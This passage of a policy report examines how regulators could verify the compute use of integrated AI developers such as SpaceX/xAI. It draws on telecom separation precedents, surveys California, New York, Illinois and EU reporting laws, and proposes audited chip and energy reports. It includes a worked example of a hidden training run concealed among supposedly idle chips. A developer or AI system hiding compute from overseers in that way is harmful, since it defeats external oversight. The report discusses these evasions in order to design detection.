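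Competitors rented a few hundred thousand lines at the start of 2006 and several million by 2010. Separating Openreach from the rest of BT probably helped, but shortly before that, Ofcom had also forced BT to cut the price of renting a line.

Functional separation left BT's management in charge of Openreach's strategy and budget. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that BT could still favor its own retail business when deciding where to invest. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because in 2013 and 2014 Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other companies for installing business lines late. Companies that had contracts with Openreach and had lost money brought this to light.

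BT agreed in 2017 to *legal separation*, which made Openreach a separate company with its own, mostly independent board. About 31,000 employees moved to it in 2018. BT still owns all of Openreach and sets its overall budget. Ofcom decided against forcing BT to sell it, partly because dividing BT's large pension scheme would have been expensive and slow. Openreach built fiber lines much faster in the following years, though new competitors and higher expected profits would also have encouraged it to build.

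### From open books to separate owners

The four cases used remedies that range from very light to very heavy. The table ranks them by how much they change the company.

| Remedy | What it adds for a regulator | Best evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to books | A right to see records the company already keeps | SEC inspectors identified $458 million in savings in five years | Cheap, but the company may not record what the regulator needs |
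| Accounting separation | Records of what one part of the company supplies to another | FCC auditors found $300 million in misallocated costs | Shared costs are partly a matter of opinion, and checking them takes many auditors |
| Separate subsidiary | A second set of managers, accounts and contracts | Competitors rented millions of BT's lines | Duplicate staff and equipment, and the owner still decides |
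| Separate ownership | A supplier with its own interests | AT&T's former local companies no longer gained by favoring it | About a decade of litigation, and lost efficiencies |

Each step costs more than the last, but the benefits rise less steadily. A separate subsidiary can add little. xAI's Southaven power plant belongs to a subsidiary, MZX Tech, yet the public learned about the turbines from lawyers in a hired plane. Greene wrote in 1982 that a separate subsidiary would not prevent cross-subsidy, although by 1987 he saw the FCC's decision to stop requiring one as a step backwards. Openreach worked better than most subsidiaries, probably because outside customers bought the same service as BT and could complain.

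Only separate ownership creates a supplier that might refuse to serve the developer. If SpaceX had to sell its data centers, the new owner would keep its own count of the chip-hours Grok used and could switch the machines off, though it might hesitate to lose such a large customer.

The number and independence of the inspectors may matter as much as the choice of remedy. The FCC's accounting rules were sensible, and its auditors found real problems when they visited, but they could rarely visit. A regulator with 50 engineers and access to the books would probably learn more about a developer than one with five engineers and an elaborate rule on separate subsidiaries.

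### How far the comparison with AI goes

The old cases resemble AI most closely in their lack of outside transactions. When one part of SpaceX supplies another, there is no outside contract or invoice, just as there was no independent sale to show what a holding company's engineering services were worth.

Launch is the nearest equivalent of the coal railways. If SpaceX raised its launch price by $10 million, its competitor Starcloud would pay the full increase, but SpaceX would spend no more than before to launch its own satellites. A rule barring SpaceX from carrying its own satellites would solve that problem, but it would also stop SpaceX from building Starmind.

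Accounting separation would work somewhat differently for computing than it did for telephones, because a safety regulator would care more about quantities than prices. Suppose SpaceX had to keep separate books for a site with 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month the chips could supply 72 million chip-hours, which the company would divide among training, Grok's users and its tenants. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would use up to 144,000 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A regulator could compare that figure with the gas supplier's invoices and ask the tenants how many chips they had rented.

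The regulator could not check how SpaceX divided the remaining chip-hours between training Grok and running it. If the company recorded 32 million chip-hours of training, enough for 10^26 FLOP, as time spent answering users, the total would still match the gas bill. But the true division is at least a matter of fact, because an AI chip mostly works on one job at a time and the company's logs show which. A telephone exchange, by contrast, serves calls and voice mail at the same time, so accountants can keep arguing about who should pay for it.

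The comparison is weaker on what a regulator can do with the information. A utility regulator that discovers a $30 overcharge can stop the utility from charging customers for it. Utilities also need approval each time they want to raise prices, which gives officials a regular occasion to inspect their accounts. AI developers set their own prices without needing approval.

A utility has an incentive to exaggerate its costs, while a developer trying to stay below a reporting threshold would understate how much computing it uses. Auditors would therefore need to look for missing entries, which are harder to find than inflated ones.

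FERC, the FCC and the SEC could act because Congress had given them lasting authority over particular companies. No American agency has similar authority over AI developers' internal dealings, so even the lightest remedy, access to a developer's books, would need a new law or the company's consent.

AI also changes much faster than the older industries did. At the FCC's pace of one check every 18 years, a chip would be obsolete long before an auditor checked it. A case that began in 2026 and took as long as AT&T's would not end until 2035.

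### The case against separation

The main objection to separation is that it solves a different problem. Congress and the courts separated companies to protect customers from high prices and competitors from unfair treatment. A safety regulator wants to know what a developer is training and to be able to stop it. The law could require the developer to provide that information and obey an order to stop, without making it sell its power plants. That would be more direct than splitting the company so that invoices between the two halves create a record.

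Separation also has drawbacks. SpaceX says it builds data centers much faster than usual, and it might lose some of that speed if separate companies had to negotiate over the building, the power and the chips. Separation would also bring back the security risks of renting, and customers might have to pay two profit margins instead of one.

Ownership rules can also outlive their purpose. The SEC asked Congress to repeal PUHCA more than 20 years before Congress did so, and in the meantime companies had to file applications for many routine decisions. In 1995 the SEC's staff thought simpler rules could eliminate nearly two-thirds of these applications. If lawmakers set boundaries between chips, data centers and models in 2027, those boundaries might make little sense by 2032.

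Some of the evidence for these costs deserves suspicion. The estimate of $1 billion a year came from AT&T, which wanted the rule removed, and the best-known economists who supported AT&T's position worked for the company. The figures for SpaceX's construction times also come from SpaceX. But Greene, who had no such interest, also thought splitting research from manufacturing could do harm.

The objection is convincing against forcing developers to sell their data centers or power plants for safety reasons alone, but much less so against requiring separate accounts. A developer already needs to know how many chips each project uses, if only to decide which project gets the next ones, so recording the figures in a standard form would cost it little. Lawmakers would also have to fund enough inspectors to visit the sites, since the audits that telephone companies commissioned themselves missed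 $300 million.

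## Reporting duties on the developer and who checks them

Three American states and the EU have put reporting duties directly on AI developers, whoever owns the machines. These duties are the strongest answer to concerns about lost chokepoints because they don't depend on a supplier. But the laws require developers to report a lot about how they manage risk and very little that an outsider could compare with a meter reading or an invoice.

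### What the laws ask

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and became the template for laws in New York and Illinois. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

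These large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally. This last duty matters for a company like SpaceX, which could run a powerful model on its own chips for months without offering it to anyone.

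Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, so a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it led to a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. Illinois added an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two laws.

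The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

| Law | Training threshold | Deadline for incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
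|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Without undue delay | The Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

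The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the California penalty, which the state attorney general enforces. SpaceX took in about $1 million every nine minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the American fines would hardly affect it. Three percent of its 2025 revenue would be about $560 million.

None of these duties depends on who owns the data center or the power plant. Corporate ownership does matter in the state laws, mainly because the revenue test counts the revenue of the developer's *affiliates*, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it. A group therefore can't avoid the extra duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but an investor without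 control presumably wouldn't count.

New York also requires developers to disclose their owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed company must name only those with at least 50%. SpaceX therefore has to disclose less to New York than it would have before its shares began trading, though securities law still requires it to disclose its large shareholders.

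None of the state laws requires developers to report how many chips they have, where their data centers are or how much electricity they use. The EU's AI Act comes closer. It requires developers to document the computing used to train a model and the energy the model consumed, and to show the documents to the AI Office on request. But a developer that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing, in which case the two numbers will agree even if both are wrong.

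### Voluntary commitments and federal bills

SpaceX also made promises to the White House in an accord it signed in September 2026 alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

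The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31. This review may be a weak check at SpaceX, whose board counts a Google executive as independent.

Government testers can see some models directly. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of its models. This access is valuable because it doesn't depend on who owns the chips. But it is voluntary, and Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models.

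In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that audits should be mandatory, because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Three bills before Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

| Bill | Who would test models | Power to block a model |
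|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with support from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The government's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law.

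The draft would also let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs presumably include computing, and officials would have to count chip-hours to enforce a limit on it. But most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. By then, SpaceX's computing capacity would be about five times as large if it kept growing at its 2026 rate.

Anthropic has offered Congress its own, weaker draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them.

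### The case for regulating the company

The best-known argument for regulating developers as companies is Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. They would base the duties on something like a company's yearly spending on AI research, instead of on the FLOP used to train each model. They think training FLOP is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because developers also improve models by letting them reason for longer. Many risks also depend on how the whole company behaves, such as how it guards its weights and uses unreleased models. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank as a whole and not just its individual loans.

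This argument applies particularly well to an integrated developer. If a thief steals a model from rented machines, the developer and the cloud provider can blame each other, and New York's law expressly allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. If Grok were stolen from Colossus II, SpaceX would have few others to blame, because it would have designed the model, run the machines and guarded the building. Lawmakers would still have to name the parent company in the law, since courts treat its subsidiaries as separate.

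Outsiders can also check some facts about a company more easily than facts about a model. SpaceX's revenue is in its audited accounts, but only SpaceX knows how many FLOP went into Grok. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York now decides which developers count as large by revenue instead of computing. (Some older descriptions of the law are still in circulation. Levi and colleagues, for example, mention a test of $100 million in computing costs that the amended text doesn't contain.) California has told its Department of Technology to consider each year whether the law's definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

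Regulating the company settles whom to question and punish, and makes it easier to decide which companies the law covers. But it doesn't give the regulator a second set of records to compare with the company's answers.

### What an outsider could confirm

| Reported fact | Who outside the developer could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | The financial auditor; anyone, if the company is listed |
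| Release of a new model | Anyone |
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | Outsiders can estimate whether it was possible, not whether it happened |
| Risks of a released model | Independent testers, in part |
| Risks of a model in internal use | Government testers, if the developer invites them |
| A critical safety incident | Victims, if they know what harmed them |
| Compliance with the framework | In Illinois, the auditor from 2028 |

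The easiest facts to confirm are mostly the least important for safety. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter rules, but the law's text supports its complaint.

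Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more favorable to the law. They see it as a first step that lets developers design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check developers' claims. They also say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Employees may be the best source of facts that outsiders can't see, and all three state laws or related rules rely on them to some extent. But the Illinois bill defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At an integrated developer, a technician who noticed thousands of undeclared chips or a turbine operator who noticed an unexplained load would be reporting their own employer, but would probably not qualify as a covered employee.

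### Late reports and lawsuits

Developers have missed deadlines they set themselves. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a new version within three months, but it took about six. It released Grok 4 that July and did not publish a report on the model's safety tests until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. Outsiders noticed these delays because the documents were supposed to be on public websites, but they would not notice if a developer left a training run out of a confidential report.

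Disputes over wording are harder to settle. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require them for that model. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the promises in its framework, but the developer can write them vaguely enough that they are difficult to break.

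xAI has gone to court over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. The company sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets and force it to speak. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports California's answer on appeal, that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

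xAI asked the appeals court on November 18, 2026 to reverse the judge's decision, and the court had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California can therefore enforce the law for now, but no court has made a final decision on whether it is constitutional. Popular AI notes that a summary might name a dataset's source and when the developer collected it, but need not list individual works. An artist who suspects that Grok was trained on her drawings may still be unable to prove it.

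The case also matters for computing rules, because SpaceX could raise the same objections to publishing its chip-hours. It would have a weaker argument against giving them to a regulator in confidence, since its competitors would not see them.

### A quarterly report for a developer that supplies itself

A more useful duty would require developers to report quantities that someone outside the company also records. It should cover any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or has enough chips to do so within a quarter. About 15,000 of the chips SpaceX was installing in 2026 would be enough, under the assumptions used earlier to estimate SpaceX's computing. Counting chips as well prevents a developer from escaping the duty by denying that it trained a large model.

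The company would file four records every quarter:

| Record | What the developer reports | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Number and model at each site, including leased chips and chips in orbit | Chip makers, server makers and leasing companies |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours at each site, with servers and cooling metered separately | The utility; for an on-site plant, an outside firm that seals and reads the meter |
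| Large training runs | Dates, chip-hours and FLOP for each run above 10^25 FLOP | Signed reports from the chips, and job logs that inspectors copy on site |
| Transfers of capacity | Chip-hours used by each division, affiliate and tenant | Tenants, who report directly to the agency |

The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would make it harder to hide a large run by splitting it into a few pieces. The total should include the computation used to generate practice answers for a model to learn from. Otherwise a developer could describe much of its reinforcement learning as ordinary use of a finished model.

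*Chips.* Nvidia would be the main check on SpaceX's chip count, but the agency shouldn't rely on it alone. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, a company at the center of a dispute over chips diverted to China, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has challenged his statement. Inspectors could compare Nvidia's sales records with the server makers' and read the serial numbers on a sample of racks.

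*Energy.* A gas supplier's invoices are a poor substitute for a meter because the gas a turbine burns per megawatt-hour varies with temperature and load. A 10% error could hide a large training run, as the example below shows. The invoices would still help catch major tampering with the meter. A satellite has no utility or gas supplier, so the agency would have to rely on its published power rating and signed reports from its chips.

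#### Who receives the report

Congress could give the job to the Commerce Department, which already tests models. Until it does, New York's new office is the most promising candidate, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act covers models that operate even partly in New York, so it could apply to Grok even though the chips are in Tennessee and Mississippi. SpaceX might well argue that the legislature never meant the office to collect electricity figures, and a court could agree.

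The agency would keep the figures for each site, project and tenant confidential. California and New York already exempt reports on internal use from their public-records laws. Once a year, the agency could publish each developer's total energy use, a rounded number of chips, the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP and whether the agency had carried out an inspection. The law should also specify from the start which other officials may see the records, so that access isn't as restricted as it is for merger filings.

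#### What triggers an inspection

An inspection would follow automatically if a site's unexplained energy could have powered a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 32 million chip-hours. It would also follow if the developer's chip count differed from the sellers' by more than 2%, if a tenant reported using less computing than the developer said it used, or if a report arrived late. The agency should visit every developer at least once a year even if none of these happens, because a dishonest report can still be consistent.

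### When the meter and the report disagree

A hypothetical site with 200,000 chips could supply 432 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. A working chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and an idle one is assumed to draw 0.5. Cooling and electrical losses normally add 20%. For now the site has only one meter.

| Reported use | Chip-hours (millions) | Energy (megawatt-hours) |
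|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 70 | 140,000 |
| Experiments and smaller runs | 42 | 84,000 |
| Answering users | 120 | 240,000 |
| Tenants | 100 | 200,000 |
| Idle | 100 | 50,000 |
| Cooling and losses | | 142,800 |
| **Expected total** | **432** | **856,800** |
| **Meter reading** | | **946,800** |
| **Unexplained** | | **90,000** |

If some of the supposedly idle chips were working, each would have drawn an extra 1.5 kilowatts, or 1.8 with cooling. The missing 90,000 megawatt-hours would then have powered 50 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well above the trigger, so the agency sends inspectors.

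They shouldn't assume the worst, because several innocent errors could produce the same gap:

| Possible explanation | What would have to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A hot summer | Cooling and losses added 33% instead of 20% | Meter the cooling equipment |
| Chips use more power than assumed | A working chip draws 2.23 kilowatts | Measure some racks |
| Idle chips use more power than assumed | An idle chip draws 1.25 kilowatts | Measure some racks |
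| New chips under test | About 17,000 extra chips ran all quarter | Delivery records |
| Chips missing from the report | The same 17,000 chips, but undeclared | Sales records and serial numbers |
| An undeclared training run | "Idle" chips worked for 50 million hours | Job logs and signed chip reports |

Measuring the cooling equipment and a few racks might take a day or two, so the inspectors would start there. If cooling and losses added 25%, the gap would shrink to 54,300 megawatt-hours, or about 29 million chip-hours, just under the trigger. The servers therefore need their own meter, which would remove most of the uncertainty about cooling.

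The method becomes less sensitive as sites grow. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 7% of this site's chip-hours but only 3% at a site with 500,000 chips, where a small error in the power per chip could hide it. Inspectors also can't tell training from answering users by energy totals alone, so they would have to read the job logs or signed reports and compare a sample with what the chips had been doing.

### How the design could fail

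Audits are weaker when the auditor depends on the developer for work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that preceded the signed law, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. The state receives a redacted copy of the report. The White House accord also lets companies hire their own auditors. The FCC's experience with audits that telephone companies commissioned suggests that such auditors can miss a lot.

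A better arrangement would let the agency choose the auditor and charge the developer for the audit. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a fee to recover administrative costs, so they would only need to extend it to cover audits.

Narrow definitions could leave much of the supply chain out of the report. The state laws count affiliates' revenue, but they put the duties on the developer that trained the model. MZX Tech owns the Southaven power plant but doesn't train models. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary but probably isn't an affiliate, and Tesla's status is debatable because the laws don't define "control". New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, which might cover several subsidiaries together. A safer definition would cover any company that owns, houses or powers chips the developer uses.

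The agencies may also lack people who can read the reports. California and Illinois gave the work to emergency-management offices. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for creating no dedicated regulator and spreading the work among different bodies. Six developers with ten large sites each would file 240 site reports a year, which a small team of engineers could probably check if the agency could hire them.

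Hiring may be the difficult part. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another went to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would solve part of this problem if Congress paid for them, and they would not depend on the developer for their wages. But they could still become too close to the people they worked beside. A 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that its examiners had grown too deferential to the banks they supervised.

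A developer could also decide to pay the fine rather than report. In New York, failing to file the ownership statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalty. The state also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current statement. The same condition should apply to the quarterly report, because SpaceX would lose much more by taking Grok offline in New York than by paying the fine.
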